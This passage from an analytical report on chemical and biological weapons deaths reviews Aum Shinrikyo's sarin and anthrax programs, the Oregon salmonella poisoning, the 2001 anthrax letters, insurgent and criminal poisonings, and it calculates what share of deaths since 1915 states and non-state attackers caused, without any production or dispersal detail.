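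The cult also used the nerve agent VX against people it regarded as enemies. In December 1994 its members killed a man in Osaka whom they suspected of spying on them, and injured two other people in similar attacks that winter. Bleek writes that all of Aum's assassination attempts with chemicals other than sarin failed, but a court later convicted Asahara of murdering the man in Osaka.

### The Tokyo subway attack

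By the time of the subway attack, the chemical program had deteriorated. An accident had closed the large plant in the summer of 1994, and the cult had tried and failed to hire Russian weapons engineers to restart it. On 1 January 1995, a national newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound. Aum's leaders panicked and destroyed most of their chemical stocks.

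In March Asahara learned that the police were about to raid the cult and ordered an attack on the subway to disrupt their plans. His chemists hurriedly made a small, impure batch of sarin. On the morning of 20 March, five cult members released it on five trains heading towards Kasumigaseki, the district that houses many government ministries. One of the dead was Kazumasa Takahashi, an assistant stationmaster who had cleared sarin from a train.

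The attack delayed the police by two days at most. They raided the cult's headquarters on 22 March and found Asahara hiding there in May. Japan hanged him and twelve of his followers in 2018.

### Why the casualty figures differ

Sources give 12, 13 or 14 deaths for the subway attack, depending on the date and purpose of the count. The court convicted Asahara of murdering 12 people in the attack. Thirteen victims had died by the end of 1996, according to The Japan Times (2020), so the murder case evidently excluded one of them. The attack left the fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, bedridden with severe brain damage at 31, and she died on 10 March 2020, aged 56.

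Some official figures are out of date. *Voices of victims, their families and the bereaved* (2020), a page from Japan's domestic intelligence agency (PSIA), gives 13 deaths and describes Asakawa's family as still caring for her, although the agency updated the page seven months after she died.

Thirteen is the best figure to compare with the state totals, which also leave out delayed deaths. Counted the same way, Matsumoto had seven deaths rather than eight.

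The number of injured is much less certain. Zanders gives more than 5,500 for Tokyo, the newspaper column that Wittes quotes gives 6,252, and The Japan Times (2025) gives more than 6,000. PSIA's figure of more than 5,800 counts people who received compensation under Japan's laws for victims of the cult.

About 50 of the survivors counted as injured had severe poisoning. Nearly 1,000 more had milder but clear symptoms, such as temporary vision problems, which is why some sources count only about 1,000 injured. The other 4,000 or more had slight symptoms or none that doctors could find, and many of them went to a hospital because they were frightened.

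Some people with milder injuries suffered lasting harm. One passenger described by PSIA developed post-traumatic stress disorder that left him afraid to take the subway, and he still had eye problems 25 years later. But the count of 6,000 injured is a misleading measure of the sarin's physical effects. The 13 deaths and roughly 50 severe poisonings are a better measure of how well the weapon worked.

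| Attack | Deaths by end of 1996 | Later deaths | People counted as injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, June 1994 | 7 | 1 | 500 to 600 |
| VX attacks on individuals, 1994–1995 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tokyo subway, March 1995 | 13 | 1 | 5,500 to 6,300 |
| All biological attacks, 1990–1995 | 0 | 0 | None confirmed |
| Total | 21 | 2 | 6,000 to 6,900 |

The 21 deaths from Aum's attacks equal about 4 percent of the 546 deaths in Binder's file of ideologically motivated attacks, even though the cult is by far the most famous case in the file.

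### How Danzig and colleagues studied the cult

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Danzig heard many officials and experts debate whether terrorists could build weapons of mass destruction. He realized that members of one group that had tried were in prison in Tokyo. Japanese officials passed on his interview requests, some prisoners agreed, and he began visiting them in 2008. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on these interviews and on letters from former leaders of the cult. A second edition in 2012 added more material from insiders.

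Their work was especially valuable on the biological program because Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical attacks, which had killed people, and apparently nobody had questioned the prisoners in detail about the rest. Bleek, one of the main sources on the findings, worked on the early stages of the project, so his account is not an independent check.

The interviews have weaknesses. The prisoners were describing events from 15 or more years earlier, and several had been sentenced to death. They had reasons to play down their own part, and the leaders who refused to talk might have told a different story. Police samples and the lack of casualties confirm that the anthrax was harmless, but only the prisoners could say what they had believed about it then. Danzig and colleagues acknowledged that their account had gaps.

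Nobody can now repeat the interviews with the prisoners who were hanged. Shizue Takahashi, whose husband was the assistant stationmaster, had wanted the prisoners to say more so that experts could learn from them. NPR (2018) reported that after the first seven executions, she said she regretted that this was no longer possible.

Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons were easier for Aum than biological ones, and probably would be for other terrorist groups trying to kill large numbers of people. They argued that a trained chemist can make a lot of progress by following written instructions, whereas growing bacteria depends more on practical experience. They also thought the chemical program was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

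Aum's chemical program clearly achieved more than its biological program, but the reasons are less clear. Aum had a trained chemist making chemical weapons and a virologist growing bacteria. If it had recruited an experienced bacteriologist and a mediocre chemist, the gap might have been much smaller. We can't separate the effect of the weapons from that of the people by looking at a single group, though Bleek's list of further obstacles suggests that a better biologist would not have been enough.

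### Two readings of the case

Some analysts find Aum's record reassuring. Rosenau (2001) argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that if a group with so much money, dedication and scientific talent could not make a biological weapon that caused mass casualties, making one must be much harder than many people had claimed. Aum's chemical program can support a similar argument. Aum worked on chemical weapons for years, but its deadliest attack killed 13 people on crowded trains, while the Syrian government's sarin attack on Ghouta probably killed more than 1,000.

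Danzig found the case more worrying. He compared the search for such weapons to Russian roulette, in which a group can pull the trigger many times without result "and then one of those chambers turns out to be loaded." Despite its bizarre ideas, bad managers and repeated accidents, Aum made a nerve agent and killed people with it. A better-run group might do much more damage. Fox News reports that Danzig also thought smaller chemical equipment and advances in synthetic biology had increased the danger from small groups.

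The Russian roulette comparison fits the chemical program better than the biological one. Aum's chemists failed to kill Ikeda, kept trying, and killed seven people at Matsumoto a few months later. Its biologists also kept trying, but more attempts could not succeed while the bacteria they released were harmless. They would have had to work out what was wrong, but the cult's leaders had discouraged honest reports of failure.

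A lot depends on whether a better-run version of Aum is likely to exist. Blind obedience to one man, secrecy and isolation from outside opinion helped make the cult willing to kill strangers on a large scale, but they also made it bad at science. Danzig and colleagues expected other terrorist groups to face the same problems, which weakens the case for expecting a more competent successor. However, competent people have joined murderous organizations before, and a group with a less erratic leader might have been as committed as Aum while avoiding many of its mistakes.

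The chemical program also came closer to a much larger attack than the death toll suggests. Aum had built a plant far bigger than the subway attack required. By the time it attacked, an accident had closed the plant and the cult, fearing the police, had destroyed most of its stocks. With another year of undisturbed work, it might have had much more sarin, of better quality. Nobody knows how many people that sarin would have killed, because the cult also had trouble spreading its agents. Still, this is a good reason not to treat 13 deaths as the most such a group could cause.

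The biological program is much less alarming than the chemical one. Aum faced several separate obstacles to building a working biological weapon and probably did not overcome the first. Rosenau's reading is therefore more convincing for biological weapons, and Danzig's for chemical ones.

Aum had unusual freedom. It had worked on these weapons for five years by the time of the subway attack, and Danzig and colleagues called the police pursuit of it "remarkably lax". Japan did not make it a crime to produce sarin until April 1995, a month after the attack. Even so, a few arrests over a land deal and one newspaper story were enough to make the cult dismantle facilities or destroy stocks. A group under steady investigation would have found the work far harder.

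## How much harm have other non-state attackers caused?

Other non-state attackers have killed far more people in total than Aum Shinrikyo, the most famous non-state group to have used chemical weapons. These attackers include insurgents, small political groups and poisoners with private grudges, and most used chemicals. Attacks with living germs have made many people ill but killed very few, even in the two best-known cases, a mass poisoning in Oregon in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001.

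### Salmonella in Oregon

In the early 1980s, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built a commune on a ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, and were soon fighting their neighbors over land use. Some of the commune's leaders decided to take over the county government in the November 1984 election. They had too few voters of their own, so they planned to make other people too ill to vote.

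That September they tested the plan in The Dalles, the county seat, by contaminating food at ten restaurants with salmonella, a bacterium that causes diarrhea and fever. At least 751 people fell ill and 45 went to the hospital, but nobody died. The cult did not repeat the attack at election time, and its bid to control the county failed. Leitenberg's *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* describes the episode as a failed attempt to influence a local election. The attack itself still worked much better than any of Aum's attacks with germs. The lack of deaths is unsurprising, because salmonella rarely kills healthy adults and the attackers wanted voters to stay at home.

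Health officials took a year to learn that it had been an attack. State and federal investigators looked for a food or supplier that the restaurants had in common and found none. Many restaurant workers had also fallen ill, so the investigators concluded that food handlers had probably spread the infection through poor hygiene. Local people suspected the commune, and an Oregon congressman, James Weaver, accused it in the House of Representatives, but no one had proof. In September 1985 Rajneesh fell out with his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, and publicly blamed her and her associates for the poisoning. Police searched the commune's medical laboratory and found salmonella that matched the outbreak strain. Sheela and the nurse in charge of the laboratory pleaded guilty and served less than three years in prison.

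If the cult's leaders had not fallen out, the outbreak might still be blamed on unwashed hands. Other small attacks may also have been mistaken for natural outbreaks. The count of 751 illnesses is itself probably too low, because The Dalles is on an interstate highway and some people who ate there would have fallen ill far away. But investigators would have looked longer and more suspiciously at an outbreak that killed dozens of people, so hidden attacks of this kind probably add more illnesses than deaths to the true total.

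### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, just after the attacks of 11 September, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to media companies in New York and Florida. The sender wrote the enclosed notes to look as if they came from Islamist extremists. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught anthrax. Eleven had the skin form and survived. The other 11 had inhaled spores, and five of them died.

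The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, none of whom was named on the envelopes. They were a photo editor at a Florida publisher, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, who probably received mail that had picked up spores from one of the letters. Doctors at first mistook some of the skin infections for spider bites. After they recognized anthrax, about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and more people might have died without the drugs. The first batch of letters included an instruction to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

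The investigation lasted more than eight years. For a long time the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The government later cleared him and paid him several million dollars to settle a lawsuit. By 2007 genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of anthrax at the same institute, and Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held it. The flask was in the care of Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years.

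The Department of Justice concluded that Ivins had sent the letters alone. He had worked by himself in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. The attacks revived his vaccine program, which had been close to failure. He also gave the FBI samples from the flask investigators considered suspect, and he threw away a book about codes shortly after they searched his house. Ivins maintained his innocence, according to Good Morning America (2011). He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

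Much of the evidence was circumstantial. Investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes. Fibers from the envelopes matched nothing they had seized, and the photocopies matched none of the machines they checked at or near laboratories that held the strain. The case therefore relied heavily on the genetic link to the flask. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, reviewed that link.

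The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link between the letters and Ivins's flask weaker than the government had claimed. It agreed that the letters contained the Ames laboratory strain and that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask. But the same mutations could have arisen independently in another stock, and the FBI had not properly explored that possibility. Someone must also have grown a new batch of spores for the letters rather than using spores straight from the flask. The review committee saw no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker needed, or whether the work took days or months. In *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the National Academies noted that the committee had no access to classified material and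 took no position on anyone's guilt.

GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a later review by the US Congress's audit office, found that the genetic tests were generally valid but that the FBI had not worked out how uncertain its results were. The FBI had also done too little to control how laboratories took its comparison samples. The auditors took no position on Ivins either.

These criticisms weaken the case that the spores came from one particular flask, and so the case against Ivins, more than they weaken the case that the attacker was an insider. Nobody disputes that the spores were the Ames strain, but laboratories around the world kept that strain for research. The committee also learned of inconsistent traces of Ames DNA at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. It found no live anthrax in those samples and recommended a fuller review. Leitenberg thinks the attacker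 was almost certainly a trained American scientist with access to dangerous strains and good working conditions. That is the most likely explanation, and Ivins remains the most likely culprit, although the government never proved his guilt in court.

### Whose attack was it?

The anthrax letters count as non-state harm because no government authorized them, and if Ivins sent them, they were also an insider attack. They could also be counted as a by-product of a state program, because the US Army kept the anthrax for vaccine tests. Someone assessing the danger of state programs, including their accidents and employees, could reasonably add the five deaths to those from the Sverdlovsk leak, even though the American program was defensive.

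Counting the anthrax letters as a state or non-state attack hardly changes the overall totals, but it greatly changes the biological ones. Leitenberg counts only four significant attempts by non-state actors to develop or use biological agents: the Oregon poisoning, Aum's program, a barely started al-Qaeda project in Afghanistan that never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the letters. Only the letters killed anyone, so if they were counted as a state attack, non-state actors would have caused no deaths with biological agents in these cases.

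The letters are best counted as non-state harm but labeled as an insider attack, so that readers don't treat them as evidence of what an ordinary terrorist could do. Leitenberg calls them an outlier for this reason, and Binder reports that non-state actors have done sophisticated work with biological agents extremely rarely, and only in criminal cases involving insiders.

### Attacks with germs before 1990

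Insiders also dominate the earlier record. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) surveyed the illicit use of biological agents since 1900 and tried to separate cases that ended in convictions from those that rested on allegations. According to a description of the survey, it covers every case Carus could find in open sources in which someone used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent. Many threats came to nothing, so the number of cases is a poor measure of harm. The survey is also incomplete, as one would expect from the Oregon case.

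Most of the well-documented attacks from before 1990 were private crimes. In Calcutta in 1933, a man had his half-brother infected with plague, with a doctor's help, in a quarrel over an inheritance. The victim died within days. In Japan in the 1960s, the authorities accused a doctor, Mitsuru Suzuki, of infecting dozens of colleagues, patients and relatives with typhoid and dysentery. A court acquitted him, but a higher court reversed the verdict and sentenced him to six years in prison. Some accounts also blame him for four deaths. In Canada in 1970, four students became seriously ill after eating food containing parasitic worm eggs, and the police suspected a roommate who was studying parasitology.

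These attackers, or their accomplices, had training and access from medical or scientific work. None seems to have killed more than a handful of people. Doctors and researchers may be easier to catch, because investigators look first at people with access to germs, but an untrained attacker would also have found it much harder to succeed.

Carus complained in 2001 that many analysts were predicting catastrophe while others dismissed the threat because of the historical record. His survey gives some support to both groups, because few people had died, but the attackers who came closest to causing serious harm were skilled, and most had gone unnoticed until after their victims fell ill.

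### Insurgents and chemical weapons

Insurgents have used chemical weapons much more often than biological ones. In June 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, released chlorine during an assault on an army camp and injured more than 60 soldiers. Binder reports that large insurgent groups have repeatedly considered chemical agents over the past 40 years, and that the agents and the ways of using them have become more sophisticated. Insurgents have rarely done more than explore the idea of using biological agents.

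The largest insurgent campaigns took place in Iraq and Syria. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs from late 2006 into 2007. On 16 March 2007, three such attacks in Anbar province made about 350 people ill. Some of the bombs killed many people, but American officers attributed nearly all of the deaths to the explosions, so a count of chemical deaths should exclude those victims.

Between 2014 and 2017 Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, used chlorine and also sulfur mustard, which it made itself. In August 2015 a mustard attack injured 35 Kurdish soldiers in northern Iraq. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW blamed the group for another mustard attack that month, on the Syrian town of Marea. In March 2016 Islamic State fired chemical rockets at the Iraqi town of Taza, where hundreds of people needed treatment and a three-year-old girl died of her injuries.

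Islamic State's chemical weapons also relied partly on expertise from a state program. The US military said in January 2015 that it had killed one of the group's chemical weapons specialists, Abu Malik, who had worked at Saddam Hussein's main chemical weapons plant before he joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. He was no longer an insider when he worked for the insurgents, because his former employer no longer existed, but he had learned his trade from a government. As his case illustrates, some of the harm caused by non-state attackers depends on knowledge that states produced.

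The number of people the gas killed is uncertain. Reports of individual attacks usually describe many injuries and few deaths. The number of attacks is also uncertain. The research firm IHS counted at least 52 chemical attacks by Islamic State in Iraq and Syria by November 2016, but Binder lists only 51 in the two countries by all non-state groups over 35 years, including al-Qaeda in Iraq's campaign. IHS may have accepted weaker allegations, or the Maryland researchers may have missed some battlefield attacks. Both are plausible because few outsiders could visit the front.

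### The Maryland database

The best overall count comes from the main event file at the University of Maryland's START, which lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. It records 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries, but Binder says these totals are probably too low.

The researchers used only public sources and did not interview anyone who had investigated the attacks. START built the file's predecessor because most existing datasets were compiled by treating all sources as equally reliable, with little effort to check whether events had happened. That earlier version left out crimes with personal motives (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014). The current file keeps roughly the same rule, but includes some apparently criminal cases where the target or setting suggests a political motive.

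Coverage is uneven. In the first phase of their update, the researchers searched again for missed cases only back to January 2000, so coverage of the 1990s may be less complete. Collection stopped in June 2024. The file also depends on what governments disclose and what journalists can reach, which matters most in war zones.

At least 191 of the 284 attacks caused no deaths from the chemical, biological or radioactive material. Another 65 were fatal, and the death toll of the other 28 is unknown. The "success" column in Binder's table of motives gives only the share of plots that became attacks. Anti-abortion extremists score 100 percent because all 22 of their recorded events were attacks. In the United States, they typically used a foul-smelling acid to close clinics, which is a serious crime but much less harmful than releasing sarin on a crowded train.

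Chemicals featured in 83.5 percent of the attacks. Only 28 attacks, about one in ten, involved a biological agent or toxin, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins. Leitenberg dismisses as spurious the reports that al-Qaeda offshoots produced the toxin ricin in Britain, France and Iraq.

The injuries are harder to interpret than the deaths, partly because sources define "injured" differently and partly because some reported attacks may not have been attacks. Around 2010, hundreds of Afghan schoolgirls fell ill in incidents that officials often blamed on Taliban poison. The World Health Organization later judged that the most likely cause was mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety spreads real symptoms through a group. A dataset that relies on news reports could easily record such incidents as attacks. The file shows a small surge in 2010, when nine of the 12 attacks it records were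 in Afghanistan.

The best-known cases, Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters, together account for less than 5 percent of the death toll. Binder does not break down the remaining deaths by attack, so a few large poisonings could account for most of them. The breakdown matters because many small attacks would suggest different dangers than a handful of large ones.

The number of attacks has fallen since the early 2000s, apart from the surges in Iraq and Syria. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any kind, including failed plots. Every recorded attack since 2021 has taken place in Ukraine or Russia.

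### Criminal poisoners

Criminals with no political aim have done a surprising amount of harm. Of the 48 attacks and attempted attacks in START's separate criminal file, 39 used a chemical and nine used a toxin, usually ricin. Individuals acting alone were responsible for 87 percent of the events in the file.

Some of these people attacked the public to hurt an employer or a business rival, and Binder finds that such attacks tend to cause more casualties than attempts to poison a particular person. In 2002, before the file's main period, the owner of a snack shop near Nanjing in China put rat poison in a competitor's food and killed about 40 people. Without a cult, a laboratory or a chemical weapons program, he killed roughly three times as many people as Aum did in the Tokyo subway.

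Attackers who injure large numbers of people do not always intend to. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal organization in Hawaii released the choking agent chloropicrin in nightclubs on five occasions. It ran a termite fumigation business and could divert the chemical from legitimate work. There is no public figure for the number of people hurt, even after a long trial. Binder notes that the group also had access to a much more dangerous fumigant. Insiders with this kind of access are common in criminal cases, though most had far less training than Ivins.

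START's file on individual attackers contains 541 people. Of these, 184 acted alone, about three-quarters of them with criminal motives. The 12 deadliest people in the file were all criminals, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Expertise seems to matter less for this kind of killing than access to food, drink or people who trust the poisoner.

The files overlap, so adding their totals would double-count some cases. The criminal event file is meant to hold cases that the main file excludes, but some of the 203 deaths caused by the 12 deadliest individuals must also appear in the criminal file if the killer struck in the years it covers.

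| Record | Years | Known deaths | Known injuries | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon salmonella poisoning | 1984 | 0 | 751 | None |
| Anthrax letters | 2001 | 5 | 17 | Probably in the main event file |
| Main event file | 1990–2024 | 546 | At least 5,845 | Includes Aum's attacks |
| Criminal event file | Mainly 2014–2023 | 64 | At least 3,180 | Little or none with the main event file |
| Twelve deadliest individual attackers | 1932–2024 | 203 | No figure | Possible with the criminal event file |

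The file of individuals also leaves out unidentified attackers, such as whoever killed seven people in the Chicago area in 1982 by putting cyanide in bottles of Tylenol, a common painkiller. The culprit is in doubt in other cases too. In 1948 a man posing as a health official persuaded the staff of a Tokyo bank to drink poison, and 12 people died. Detectives first looked for a veteran of the Japanese army's secret weapons units, including Unit 731, but a court convicted a painter, Sadamichi Hirasawa, and sentenced him to death. Many people in Japan thought him innocent. The government never carried out the sentence, and he died in prison in 1987.

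Political poisonings before 1990 could also affect many people. In April 1946, a group of Jewish Holocaust survivors poisoned bread intended for German prisoners, many of them former SS men, at an American camp near Nuremberg. More than 2,000 prisoners fell ill. The group had hoped to kill thousands, but there were no confirmed deaths.

Any total for criminals also depends on whether it includes ordinary murders, since killing a spouse with arsenic is a deliberate use of a toxic chemical. Nobody has counted how many such murders have occurred worldwide since 1915, but they may well outnumber the 546 deaths in the main event file. In and around the Hungarian village of Nagyrév, women poisoned dozens of husbands and other relatives between about 1914 and 1929, and some estimates run to 300 victims. It makes sense for a comparison of mass-casualty harm to leave out murders of one or two people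 and keep attacks like the one near Nanjing, but the resulting total is only a minimum for deaths caused by non-state poisoners.

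## What share of the deaths belongs to each side?

States caused between 96 and almost 100 percent of the deaths from chemical and biological weapons since 1915, even when the Nazi gas chambers are not counted. Their share since 1990 is much less certain and could be anywhere from 34 to 75 percent. Non-state attackers carried out more of the documented attacks in that period than states did.

### Adding up the two sides

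The state share is state deaths divided by the sum of state and non-state deaths. Both totals are uncertain, so the lowest possible share comes from the low state total and the high non-state total, and the highest comes from the high state total and the low non-state total.

The state total is between 35,870 and 184,277 deaths. Chemical weapons killed between 32,150 and 144,303 people in war, Japan's biological warfare killed between 3,650 and 39,700, and the biological programs after 1945 killed between 70 and 274. These figures are unrounded so that readers can easily check the arithmetic, but the underlying estimates are far less precise.

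The non-state total is harder to assemble because the records overlap and cover different years.

| Non-state deaths since 1915 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological attacks since 1990 | 546 | 980 |
| Criminal event file, mainly 2014–2023 | 64 | 64 |
| Twelve deadliest individual poisoners | 0 | 203 |
| Tokyo bank poisoning (1948) and Tylenol murders (1982) | 19 | 19 |
| Murders with germs or toxins, 1915–2000 | 7 | 13 |
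| Polish resistance in the Second World War | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 636 | 1,479 |

The two figures in the first row come from the same University of Maryland database. Binder counts 546 deaths from 1990 to 2024. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version and counts 980 from 1990 to 2020. Binder includes only people killed by the chemical, biological or radioactive material itself, while the 2023 paper gives total fatalities, which may include people killed by explosions, such as those from al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine truck bombs. If so, Binder's figure is the better one for this comparison. The Maryland researchers may also have lowered the count by removing doubtful cases or correcting old entries.

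In the older version, Cambodia averaged 12 deaths per event over about 20 events, or roughly 240 of the 980 deaths. Binder lists Cambodia among the countries where attacks took place during an active insurgency.

The low total leaves out the twelve poisoners because some of their victims may already appear in other rows. The count of murders with germs or toxins comes mainly from Carus, who confirmed ten such deaths in the twentieth century, all caused by criminals. One victim died in 1910 and two others between 1909 and 1918, so seven to nine belong in a count that starts in 1915. The high figure adds the four deaths that some accounts attribute to the Japanese doctor Mitsuru Suzuki.

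Carus also reports a Polish official's unconfirmed claim that resistance fighters killed 200 Germans with biological agents. Even if the claim is true, these deaths might count toward the states' share, because much of the Polish resistance answered to a government in exile.

### The state share under five counts

For all use since 1915, the lowest state share of deaths is 35,870 ÷ (35,870 + 1,479), or 96.0 percent. The highest is 184,277 ÷ (184,277 + 636), or 99.7 percent. The other rows use the same method.

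| Count | State deaths | Non-state deaths | Lowest state share | Highest state share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use since 1915 | 35,870–184,277 | 636–1,479 | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Without the First World War | 15,870–93,277 | 636–1,479 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Biological agents only | 3,720–39,974 | 12–232 | 94.1% | Almost 100% |
| 1990–2024 only | 650–1,800 | 610–1,247 | 34.3% | 74.7% |
| All use, with the gas chambers and Jonestown | 2,735,870–2,884,277 | 1,536–2,379 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

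Leaving out the First World War removes more than half of the low estimate of deaths caused by states, but lowers the states' minimum share of deaths by less than five percentage points. The doubtful figure of 56,000 Russian gas deaths therefore has almost no effect on the comparison.

The last row adds 2.7 million deaths at the Nazi killing centers to the state side and 900 at Jonestown to the non-state side. Adding only the Jonestown deaths would lower the states' minimum share for all use to 93.8 percent.

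### Biological deaths depend on Japan

The low non-state total for biological agents is 12, made up of the five deaths from the 2001 anthrax letters and seven of the murders confirmed by Carus. The high total adds the 13 murders and the 200 alleged Polish killings to Tin and colleagues' figure of 19 biological deaths since 1990, some of them from toxins.

The state share stays high even with a much lower estimate for Japan. Documents record 850 deaths in Unit 731's experiments up to July 1943. Excluding those labeled as suicides or mustard gas cases, and those from an epidemic that may have been natural, leaves 738. The lowest count for the plague attack on Ningbo adds 74, for a total of 812. This assumes that Japan's other biological attacks killed nobody, which is certainly wrong. Even so, 812 deaths would be 78 percent of the combined total using the high non-state figure, or 96 percent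 if that figure excludes the Polish claim.

Without Japan, the state total is much smaller, at 70 to 274 deaths from 1946 onward, compared with 6 to 24 for non-state actors. The only confirmed state deaths in that period were accidental, so the state share of deliberate killings with germs since 1945 is zero unless Rhodesia spread anthrax. Non-state attackers therefore committed every confirmed deliberate killing with germs in the past 80 years, even though states account for a high share of all biological deaths since 1915.

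*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives similar figures for recent non-state attacks. It cites a 2015 risk analysis that listed 24 crimes involving biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. One of the crimes killed one person, and the anthrax letters were the only fatal bioterrorism incident. Many of the 66 cases were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody.

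### Moving the anthrax letters and removing Sverdlovsk

Moving the anthrax letters to the state side, or leaving out the Sverdlovsk leak because it was an accident, makes no meaningful difference to the biological count over the whole period. But leaving out Sverdlovsk has a large effect on the count after 1945.

| Rule | State share since 1915 | State share since 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 94% to almost 100% | 74% to 98% |
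| Anthrax letters moved to the state side | 94% to almost 100% | 80% to almost 100% |
| Sverdlovsk removed | 94% to almost 100% | 14% to 97% |

Without Sverdlovsk, the high figure for the later period depends almost entirely on the Rhodesian epidemic, which nobody has shown to be an attack. Removing its 182 deaths as well changes the range to 14 to 54 percent, but so few deaths remain that they cannot show which side was more dangerous with biological weapons after 1945.

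### The years since 1990

The main state campaign since 1990 is Syria's, which killed between 650 and 1,800 people. The state share is 54 to 77 percent if the non-state total includes only the 546 deaths Binder counts. Adding the deaths in the criminal file raises the non-state total to 610. Using Tin and colleagues' higher figure and including the twelve poisoners, some of whom struck before 1990, raises it to 1,247. Across these two larger totals, the state share ranges from 34 to 75 percent.

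States probably still caused more of the deaths. The best count for Syria, 1,514 deaths, is higher than even the largest non-state total. Non-state attackers caused more only if the Syrian toll is near the bottom of its range and the Maryland total is well above Binder's. The state total also omits about 130 hostages who died in Moscow in 2002, nearly all from an incapacitating gas that Russian forces pumped into a theater to end a siege. Including them would raise the lowest estimate of the states' share from 34 to 38 percent.

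However, this result depends on the years chosen. Starting the count in 1988 would add the Iraqi attack on Halabja and more than double the lowest state share, to 76 percent. If the count ended in 2011, before the first documented chemical attack in Syria, non-state attackers would have caused most of the deaths. Three-quarters of the Syrian deaths happened at Ghouta in a single day, so the state lead since 1990 depends heavily on one attack.

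Two other measures for the same years favor the non-state side.

| Measure, 1990–2024 | State | Non-state | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 650–1,800 | 610–1,247 | 34% to 75% |
| Injuries | 3,245–5,935 (Ghouta only) | 9,025–10,779 | 23% to 40% |
| Attacks | 217 (Syria only) | 332 | 40% |

The low state figure for injuries comes from three hospitals that treated survivors of the Ghouta attack, and the high one comes from the Syrian Network for Human Rights. The non-state figures combine ideological and criminal attacks. The state figures omit everyone injured elsewhere in Syria, so the non-state lead is probably smaller than it looks. The two sides would be level at the lower non-state figure if the Syrian government's more than 200 other attacks injured about 3,100 people in total, or roughly 15 per attack. A single chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita injured 35. If Ukraine's claim that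 3,000 of its soldiers needed medical care is also true, states may well be ahead, but the totals are too close to tell which side injured more people.

Non-state attackers account for more of the documented attacks than states do, with 284 ideological attacks and attempts and 48 criminal ones, or 332 in total. But including the 14,000 incidents that Ukraine attributes to Russia would raise the state share from 40 to 98 percent. The number of attacks is also a poor guide to harm, because dropping one tear gas grenade counts as much as the sarin attack on Ghouta.

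Non-state actors lead more clearly in attacks with germs and toxins. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, and Binder's main file has 28 since 1990. No state is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in those years.

### How far do other counts agree?

Published counts of non-state harm differ far more than the two Maryland totals do. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 incidents but only 44 deaths and 996 injuries. Its figures for the sarin attack in Tokyo, seven dead and 500 injured, are very close to those for Aum Shinrikyo's earlier attack in Matsumoto and may have been entered by mistake. Its total is too low to be useful here. At the other extreme, *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks* quotes US government statistics on 239 chemical attacks between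 1950 and 2005 that averaged seven deaths each, or about 1,670 in total. Using this total instead of Tin and colleagues' 980 would lower the minimum state share for all use since 1915 from 96 to 94 percent.

Few publications cover both sides. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* lists 121 incidents by states and non-state actors from prehistory to October 2023, with at least 2,930,769 deaths, close to the 2.7 to 2.9 million in the count that includes the gas chambers. The review omits the Nazis' use of carbon monoxide and attributes the killings to Zyklon B, but a state was responsible either way. The two totals are not fully independent, because they share some figures, such as 90,000 gas deaths in the First World War.

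Almost all the known victims of biological weapons were Chinese people, most of them civilians, killed in Japanese operations, according to a history published by the US National Defense University's press. That agrees with the calculation here. Counting cases instead of deaths gives a very different split. In an older survey, Carus confirmed 180 cases involving terrorists, criminals or unknown perpetrators, and found compelling evidence for only 11 cases of covert state activity. That makes the non-state share 94 percent, but 137 of the 180 cases were threats or hoaxes, and the survey was not designed to cover open warfare.

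Frerichs, Salerno and colleagues (2004), in *Historical Precedence and Technical Requirements of Biological Weapons Use*, compared states and non-state actors for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. They found that non-state actors were generally more willing than states to use pathogens and toxins. They also list about 20 states with confirmed or suspected biological weapons programs, only a few of which may have used the weapons. Their finding is consistent with the record, in which non-state actors carried out more attacks but states caused a high share of the deaths because Japan's few attacks were much deadlier.

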